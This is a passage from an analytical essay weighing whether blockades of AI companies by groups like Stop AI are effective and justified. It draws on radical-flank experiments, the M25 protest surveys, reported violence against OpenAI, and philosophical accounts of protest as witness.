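The second study, of 455 people in the United States, used a campaign against fracking. This time the peaceful group's gain was not statistically significant (*d* = 0.16). The violent group had less support beside a peaceful group than beside another violent one (*d* = 0.54). People who already sympathised with the cause reacted most strongly to the tactics, and among them the peaceful group did gain support.

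Dasch and colleagues suggest that the difference may have arisen because only the second article said that the two groups had once been one and had split over tactics. PauseAI and Stop AI have a similar history, so PauseAI may have less to gain from the contrast than the first study implies. The radical groups in these studies harassed people who ignored their petition, injured a guard or rioted, and nobody knows whether people sitting in front of a door would produce the same contrast.

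### The surveys around the M25 blockade

In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab had the polling company YouGov survey a nationally representative sample of 1,741 people just before the campaign, and 1,415 of them again just after it. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the study in a scientific journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024).

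Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The Climate Emergency Fund's *Literature Review* (2026) gives a larger rise, from 50.4% to 53.7%, but Social Change Lab reports those figures as support for the group's goals. The fund pays for disruptive climate protest, so it has an interest in the larger number.

The survey had no control group, and the United Nations climate conference COP27 took place at the same time. Social Change Lab therefore also checked whether people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil had become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. They had, by 0.09 points for each extra point of awareness. Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, which would account for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support. On these figures, the protests explain perhaps a third of the rise.

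Even that third is uncertain, because people who follow climate news closely will hear more about both Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policy, whereas one might expect general interest in the climate to go with both. That reply is reasonable, but the lack of a link to policy support is a problem for the protesters. Support for climate policy rose during the campaign, probably because of COP27, but it rose less among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more, although this could be chance (*p* = 0.19).

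There were also weak signs of polarisation. As people heard more about Just Stop Oil, those who already identified with Friends of the Earth tended to become keener on climate policy, while others tended to become less keen.

Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* describes three earlier surveys, which covered protests in April 2022 and found no loss of support for climate policy. Social Change Lab suspects that the April protests were better received because they blocked oil depots and caused ordinary people less trouble. If so, blocking an AI company's door should also provoke less anger than blocking a road.

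### Three kinds of support

Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports another pair of experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which disruptive climate protests turned people against the activists but not against the wider movement or its cause. The table shows support for the radicals, the moderates and the cause separately.

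| Study | The radicals | The moderates | The cause or policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues, six experiments | Lost support in all six | Not the subject of the study | Lost support in five |
| Simpson and colleagues, two experiments | Lost support in both | Small gain in both | No change |
| Dasch and colleagues, first study | No significant loss | Moderate gain | Not the subject of the study |
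| Dasch and colleagues, second study | Moderate loss | Gain only among sympathisers | Not the subject of the study |
| Social Change Lab, M25 surveys | Better known | Small gain | Rose, probably because of COP27 |
| Joly and colleagues, Germany | Their actions lost approval | No change | No change |
| French preprint | Lost support | No gain | Lost support |

Disruption usually makes the protesters less popular, though it sometimes helps moderates a little. It either reduces support for the policy the protesters want or leaves it unchanged. None of these studies clearly shows an increase in that support, which is what a campaign for a ban most needs.

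Blockaders may answer that they don't mind being disliked if moderates benefit. But the moderates still have to turn their extra support into votes, donations or laws, and their goals may differ from the blockaders'. A blockade that made PauseAI more popular would help the campaign for a pause more than it would help Stop AI's campaign for a permanent ban.

### What may not carry over to AI protest

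There appear to be no published experiments or polls on how people react to protests against AI, so activists and critics have to extrapolate from protests about other issues.

Climate change was already a familiar issue. About 87% of British adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil even before it disrupted the M25, and Friends of the Earth was well known too. Social Change Lab thinks the radical flank effect may work best in large movements like the climate movement, where people can easily tell the radicals from the moderates. Someone who has only just heard of PauseAI and Stop AI could easily confuse them.

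AI protests are also very small. The M25 protest was small too, often with only one or two people on each gantry, but it disrupted thousands of journeys. *Go Mobilize*, which compares AI protests with those against genetically modified crops, reports that AI protests have received a lot of media coverage for their size. But if 5% of adults heard about a sit-in and support for moderates rose by three percentage points among them, national support would rise by only 0.15 points. A poll of 1,400 people has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, so an ordinary poll would not detect a benefit or a backlash of this size.

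Americans were already wary of AI. In a YouGov (2026) survey that ended on 2 April, 54% of adults described themselves as cautious about advances in AI and 47% as concerned. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. Protesters therefore have less need to alarm people, and may gain less by doing so. If Dasch and colleagues are right that sympathisers react most strongly to tactics, a wary public might also be especially quick to reject a blockade and to favour more moderate groups.

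People can be wary of AI without wanting it banned. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and found that most preferred safety measures over either an outright ban or no rules. The institute is an advocacy group as well as a pollster, but its result is consistent with the record of lawful campaigns, which have won safety rules but no ban.

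None of the studies surveyed employees of a blockaded company. Google's staff had enough bargaining power to end its work on Project Maven, so engineers' opinions of a blockade could matter more than the average voter's. Blockades also keep engineers out of their workplace, and threats frighten them.

### The OpenAI lockdown and the attack on Altman's home

OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices on 21 November 2025 after an internal alert that an activist linked to Stop AI had expressed interest in "causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". The company told staff to take off their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with its logo, according to the Wired report excerpted in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. A senior member of its security team told them there was no sign of an active threat. The next day Stop AI identified the activist as Sam Kirchner, its missing co-founder.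 He was still missing in April 2026, Goldman reported.

Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, but the reputational damage spread beyond the two groups. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* blamed the wider language of AI catastrophe. It is fair to ask whether predictions of extinction could push a troubled person towards violence, but asking this also shifts the debate from whether AI is dangerous to whether people should say it is, and casts suspicion on researchers who have never been to a protest.

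Critics could associate the attempted firebombing of Sam Altman's home on 10 April 2026 even more directly with the moderate group, PauseAI, despite its rule against breaking the law. The headline of The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) described the suspect as likely a PauseAI follower. In December 2025 he had written on PauseAI's chat server that it was "time to actually act". A moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban, and PauseAI removed him after the attack.

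Common Dreams' *Suspect Arrested After Molotov Cocktail Thrown at Home of OpenAI CEO* (2026) quotes Stop AI as saying that, as far as it knew, nobody ever associated with the group had taken part in the attack. But the suspect had once posted on the group's forum, and open forums make it hard for any group to say who is associated with it.

Violence also makes repression more likely. Dasch and colleagues cite 2015 research that linked radical flanks to more repression of both moderates and radicals. After the attack on Altman's home, federal prosecutors said they could treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed intent to influence public policy, according to Gamereactor's *Man charged over Molotov attack targeting OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. The prosecutors were speaking about one defendant, but lawful protesters also want to influence public policy and have reason to worry if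 officials begin to see them as potential terrorists.

The attack's effect on public support is hard to determine. The YouGov survey ended eight days before the attack, and the AI Policy Institute's survey two months later used different questions. The size of later protests doesn't show the effect either, because nobody knows how many people would have come without the attack.

PauseAI has reasons beyond violence to keep its distance from disruptive groups. Felix De Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US, told Transformer that climate change had become politically polarised in the United States and that his movement must avoid this "at all costs". The M25 surveys give his worry some support. Simpson and colleagues also suggest that moderates who publicly distance themselves from radicals could benefit more from the contrast. PauseAI could therefore condemn blockades and still gain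 from them, although other researchers disagree about whether distance helps.

### How backlash counts against a blockade twice

Backlash can make a blockade less proportionate by lowering the chance that it achieves its aim, p(a), or by adding to the harm, C(a). In the earlier invented example, the blockade had a 10% chance of persuading a company to publish its safety tests, an aim worth 1,000 hours, and took 30 hours from other people. Its balance was 70, compared with 50 for doing nothing.

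Suppose that backlash lowers the chance to 8.5%, and that extra security checks and police restrictions on lawful marches take up another ten hours of other people's time.

| Effect of backlash | Chance of success | Harm in hours | Balance | Better than doing nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30 | 70 | Yes |
| Lowers the chance only | 8.5% | 30 | 55 | Yes |
| Adds harm only | 10% | 40 | 60 | Yes |
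| Does both | 8.5% | 40 | 45 | No |

Either effect alone would leave the blockade proportionate, but the two together would make it disproportionate. An organiser who considers only whether she will lose supporters, or only whether others will suffer for what she does, could therefore wrongly judge it proportionate.

If losing public support matters only because it makes the company less likely to publish its tests, critics should count it against the protest's chance of success and not again as a harm. The harms should include only separate losses, such as employees' fear, the burden on lawful marchers or the defeat of an unrelated safety law.

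A positive radical flank effect would strengthen the case for the blockade in the same calculation. If PauseAI became more popular and this raised the chance of publication to 11%, the blockade's balance would be 80, slightly more than the petition's 78. The blockade would then also pass the test of last resort. A change of one percentage point can therefore change the verdict, and we cannot tell from studies of other movements whether an AI blockade would cause a change of that size, or in which direction.

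Activists could learn more without blocking another entrance. Following Joly and colleagues, they could show people two versions of a news story, one with protesters on the pavement outside an AI company and the other with them in front of its entrance. They could then ask both AI engineers and voters what they think of the protesters, PauseAI and a ban.

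## Protest as witness when success is unlikely

Even if experiments showed that blocking an AI company's door wins nobody over, an activist might still want to protest as a form of witness, because she thinks some things are worth refusing or saying even if they change nothing. A philosopher writing on the American Philosophical Association's blog (2025) argues that some protests were worthwhile even though they failed to end the oppression they opposed. On this view, saying "no" can be important even if one is pessimistic about the results.

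AI protesters still hope for results. Halfway through his hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025, Guido Reichstadter pointed in the online interview *Day 16 Hunger Strike* to the children's march in Birmingham, Alabama, which he said led directly to the Civil Rights Act. But he and Wynd Kaufmyn have also given reasons for protesting that don't depend on changing a law or stopping a company. Philosophers and religious writers have defended at least four such reasons, which do not all support the same acts.

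### Refusing to take part

Thoreau, in *On the Duty of Civil Disobedience*, defends his refusal to pay tax to a government that protected slavery and had invaded Mexico. He says people need not devote themselves to ending even an enormous wrong, but they must at least avoid supporting it. His concern was "that I do not lend myself to the wrong which I condemn".

Thoreau argues against the English moralist William Paley, who thought people should decide whether to resist a government by weighing the danger and grievance against the probability and expense of putting things right. Paley's rule is close to the tests of proportionality and chance of success. Thoreau replies that in some cases people must do justice whatever the consequences. In his example, if I have unjustly taken a plank from a drowning man, I must give it back even if I then drown.

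The example is persuasive partly because the person who bears the loss is the one who took the plank. It doesn't show that I may take a plank from a third swimmer to put things right.

Thoreau's argument fits employees of AI companies. When a tax-gatherer asked Thoreau what to do, Thoreau told him to resign. An engineer who believes her work endangers everyone can take the same advice. She doesn't have to show that resigning will slow the company down, because she stops taking part even if someone replaces her within a week. Her decision is harder if she works on safety and thinks the danger would grow without her.

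Kaufmyn did not work at OpenAI, so she could not resign. An outsider supports AI development mainly as a customer or an investor, and can lawfully stop by cancelling a subscription or selling shares. Chaining a door stops other people from taking part rather than withdrawing the protester's own support, so it needs a different defence.

Thoreau also tells his readers to let their lives be "a counter friction to stop the machine", which sounds more like a blockade. But he says this about a government that requires people to be agents of injustice, and OpenAI requires nothing of Kaufmyn. Thoreau's own disobedience was much narrower. He kept paying the highway tax because he wanted to be a good neighbour.

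### Keeping faith with one's convictions

Reichstadter said he could not live with himself "if I let the society sleepwalk into disaster". His statement about the strike, quoted in Futurism, ends with "Let us act as if this emergency is real." Someone who says that AI will probably kill her children but carries on as usual seems to be failing to live by her beliefs.

Brownlee, whose book *Conscience and Conviction* (2012) makes a case for civil disobedience, thinks the law should recognise this. In her report for the Canadian court, she outlines a "demands-of-conviction" defence for non-violent climate activists. She adapts it from Jeremy Horder, a former law commissioner in Britain, who would excuse some acts of conscientious objection. Brownlee thinks the excuse applies more readily to some civil disobedience, because the people who commit it are willing to be seen and to bear the risks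 of holding to their convictions. Kaufmyn seems to qualify, since she said "I'm willing to accept the consequences" when her trial opened, according to Gazetteer SF.

But a person who offers an excuse is not claiming she acted rightly. Kaufmyn's conviction may be a reason to judge her less harshly or to shorten her sentence. It doesn't show that she was right to chain the door, since people can hold opposite beliefs just as sincerely. A father who is certain that AI will cure his daughter's illness might feel obliged to block the doors of a legislature that is about to ban it.

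A protester's conviction doesn't limit what they may do, so any limits have to come from something else, such as other people's rights. Reichstadter said he had to do "everything in my power" for his children. Taken literally, that would include violence, which Stop AI rejects.

### Defending dignity against a threat one cannot stop

Daniel Statman's argument about honour starts from cases much more desperate than a blockade. In one, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, killers have surrounded a man called Wayne, who has a few bullets left and could shoot one or two of them before the others kill him. If he may use force only when it might save him, he has to submit, and Statman thinks a theory with that result must be mistaken. He argues that by resisting, victims can communicate to the aggressor, to themselves and to any audience that they are "not just passive objects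 to be trodden upon".

AI activists talk in similar terms. In *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, Wilkins quotes Reichstadter's complaint that AI companies have no right to be "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives". On the day Kaufmyn's trial opened, David Krueger said that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads" and that people were being told to "lie down and take it".

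Unlike Wayne's attackers, AI companies are not trying to kill anyone. But a company that knowingly risks people's lives without asking them treats their consent as unimportant, so the activists' complaint is reasonable if the danger is real.

If the companies are insulting people in this way, they are insulting everyone, so Kaufmyn needs no special connection to OpenAI to object. But they are also insulting the cleaners and visitors whom a blockade delays, and nobody has asked those people whether they want to join the protest. Hardly anyone would say Wayne may shoot a person sheltering beside him to show the killers that he is not afraid.

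In *Necessity and Liability*, Bowen (2016) cites Helen Frowe's view that being treated as someone who may be harmed is not as bad as suffering the harm. Bowen thinks there are exceptions, such as a bigot's contemptuous flick on the ear, but agrees that defending one's honour is most plausible as a justification for less severe harms. He thinks a victim who could safely retreat might at most be allowed to break her attacker's leg to defend her honour, but not to kill him. By the same reasoning, activists defending their dignity cannot justify as much disruption as they could if they were actually preventing human extinction.

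Flanigan (2023), in *Futile Resistance as Protest*, argues that the appeal to honour fails because futile resistance is not really a form of defence. He instead justifies such resistance as protest, which expresses the victim's rejection of the wrong and is a fitting response when resistance is futile. Weeping at a funeral is similarly fitting, even though it doesn't bring back the dead.

This account may describe what some AI activists feel better than talk of honour does. But it is meant for people who cannot avert the threat, and AI activists are not clearly in that position while legislators are proposing bans and many lawful methods remain untried. An activist who calls a blockade the first step towards ending AI development, as Reichstadter has done, cannot easily also defend it as a fitting response to hopelessness.

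### Telling people a truth they need

The Book of Ezekiel compares a prophet to a watchman who must blow a trumpet when he sees an army coming. He is to blame if he never blows it, but people who hear it and ignore it are responsible for what happens to them. Christian pacifists who hammered on the nose cones of nuclear warheads also meant to warn people, and to act out the biblical image of beating swords into ploughshares. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars consider such damage compatible with non-violence if it is minor and clearly related to the message.

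Kaufmyn expressed the same idea when she said she would go to jail to "sound the alarm", as IBTimes UK reported. In his statement, Reichstadter called on everyone who understands the danger to "speak the truth with courage".

The watchman in Ezekiel has done his duty once people can hear his trumpet, whether or not they act on it. That is a much lower standard of success than winning a ban, but a watchman who blows his trumpet in an empty field doesn't meet it. To justify a protest as truth-telling, activists therefore need some reason to think that people will hear of it, understand what it is about and learn something from it.

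Stop AI has not always drawn much attention. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial. Kaufmyn partly blamed the short notice from the court and said many people were probably watching online. Her jail term drew far more attention, including from newspapers abroad.

The hunger strikes of 2025 also reached an audience, but Dario Amodei, whom Reichstadter most wanted to reach, did not respond. Reichstadter had demanded that Amodei meet him, acknowledge that AI threatens human existence and call for an end to its development. He stopped after 30 days because, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down".

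But other people noticed. Michaël Trazzi said he had begun his own strike outside Google DeepMind in support of Reichstadter. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist, joined Reichstadter outside Anthropic. She had already become worried about AI about three months earlier, after meeting him and others at a protest about immigration. One supporter argued online that Anthropic was a good place for a hunger strike because many of its employees care about safety and would discuss it among themselves, though it is not publicly known whether they did.

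Reichstadter also said that many of the strangers he talks to immediately agree that AI companies will "end up killing us all". If so, those people already accept the warning and need a reason to do something about it. A protest that gives them one has to be judged by whether they act.

### Costs borne and costs imposed

People who act on conscience are often accused of moral self-indulgence, which means caring more about keeping their own hands clean than about what happens to anyone else. The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, an essay in his book *Moral Luck* (1981), thought the accusation fair when a person's concern has shifted from other people to their own virtue. He did not think that refusing to do what would have the best results was enough to justify it.

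A hunger striker who is thinking about his children's future is not self-indulgent by that standard. An activist who expects her blockade to achieve nothing, but wants to feel that she did something, is much closer to self-indulgence, and the charge is most serious if her blockade costs a courier part of a day's pay.

The cost of a protest can be divided into two parts. Let B(x) be the cost that the protesters willingly bear, and let I(x) be the cost they impose on people who have not agreed to it. The total is

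B(x) + I(x)

An adult may accept a heavy burden herself (B) for her own reasons, just as she may give away her savings or climb a dangerous mountain. But she can't consent on other people's behalf to the burden her protest imposes on them (I). Harming people who are not liable requires a lesser-evil justification, and one activist's clear conscience is not a large enough good to provide it. If it were, the most fanatical protesters would be permitted to impose the greatest burdens on everyone else.

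| Act | Cost borne by those who act | Cost imposed on others |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer resigns | Her salary and her influence in the company | Extra work for colleagues |
| Stop AI's vigil at City Hall, December 2025 | Their time | Almost none |
| Reichstadter's hunger strike, September 2025 | 30 days without food and a risk to his health | Distress to people close to him, pressure on Anthropic's staff |
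| The OpenAI blockade, February 2025 | Kaufmyn's jail term, fines and fees | Loss of the entrance, police and court time |

Witness can justify the first three much more easily than the blockade. Kaufmyn's willingness to go to jail is good evidence that she is sincere, but it doesn't compensate the people she kept out, and it wouldn't give anyone the right to delay workers such as cleaners.

Activists could reduce the cost they impose on others (I) by compensating them. According to the encyclopedia's entry on self-defence, people harmed as a lesser evil keep their rights and are owed compensation. Organisers who set aside money for workers' lost wages would turn part of I into a cost they bear themselves (B). They would still need to justify the disruption, because the workers never agreed to be delayed and repaid.

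A hunger strike can also seriously harm people other than the striker. Reichstadter has two children, who could have lost their father. Thomas Sorgen, who is 71, said she might begin a hunger strike herself, and a striker who encourages someone of that age to stop eating bears some responsibility if she is harmed.

The terms of a hunger strike help determine whether it applies pressure as well as bearing witness. If a striker says he will fast for ten days and then stop, the company's leaders can refuse his demands without feeling responsible for his death. If he says he will fast until the chief executive gives in, he is also applying pressure, which he needs to defend separately. Reichstadter's strike combined witness and pressure, since he made demands of Amodei but stopped when his health began to fail.

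### Would a lawful vigil bear the same witness?

Bowen raises another objection to Statman that applies directly to blockades. He asks why a victim must hurt her attacker to affirm her worth if she could affirm it harmlessly. His example is Gandhi's followers, who responded peacefully to brutality during the Salt March. Bowen adapts the objection from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who responded to the view that society punishes criminals to denounce their crimes by asking why a solemn public statement would not do that just as well.

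Statman replies that a person like Gandhi escapes degradation because he has overcome his concern about honour, not because he is non-violent. Bowen thinks the rest of us should also stop wanting to affirm our honour by harming people.

A blockader faces the same question. If the purpose of her protest is to express something, she has to explain why she could not express it in a lawful vigil on the pavement. Let W(x) be the value of a protest as witness. If neither protest will change anything else, the blockade is better than the vigil only if

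W(blockade) − W(vigil) > I(blockade) − I(vigil)

This repeats the last-resort comparison but replaces the chance of success with the value of witness. If the vigil takes two hours of other people's time and the blockade takes 30, the blockade's value as witness must exceed the vigil's by at least 28 hours of that time. Nobody can measure this value precisely, but activists can still say what they think the blockade adds.

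Disruption adds little to an outsider's refusal to take part, because she withdraws no support from the company whether or not her protest is disruptive. She doesn't need disruption to prove her sincerity either. Few people would doubt the sincerity of someone who had gone without food for a month, and Reichstadter did that without blocking anyone's way.

The OpenAI blockaders could have moved when the police told them to and kept objecting to OpenAI as loudly as before. Some activists may find such obedience humiliating, but the blockaders would have given way only about where to stand.

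Truth-telling gives activists a better reason to break the law, because arrests can attract the attention of people who would never notice a vigil. More people heard Kaufmyn's warning because she went to jail. But this reason depends on results, so activists need evidence of who heard the message and whether a lawful protest could have reached them.

Even if an arrest gets the message heard, protesters can risk arrest without blocking a door. The OpenAI blockaders could have sat beside the entrance, leaving it clear, and refused to go. They would still have risked arrest for trespass and taken up police and court time, but everyone else could have walked in.
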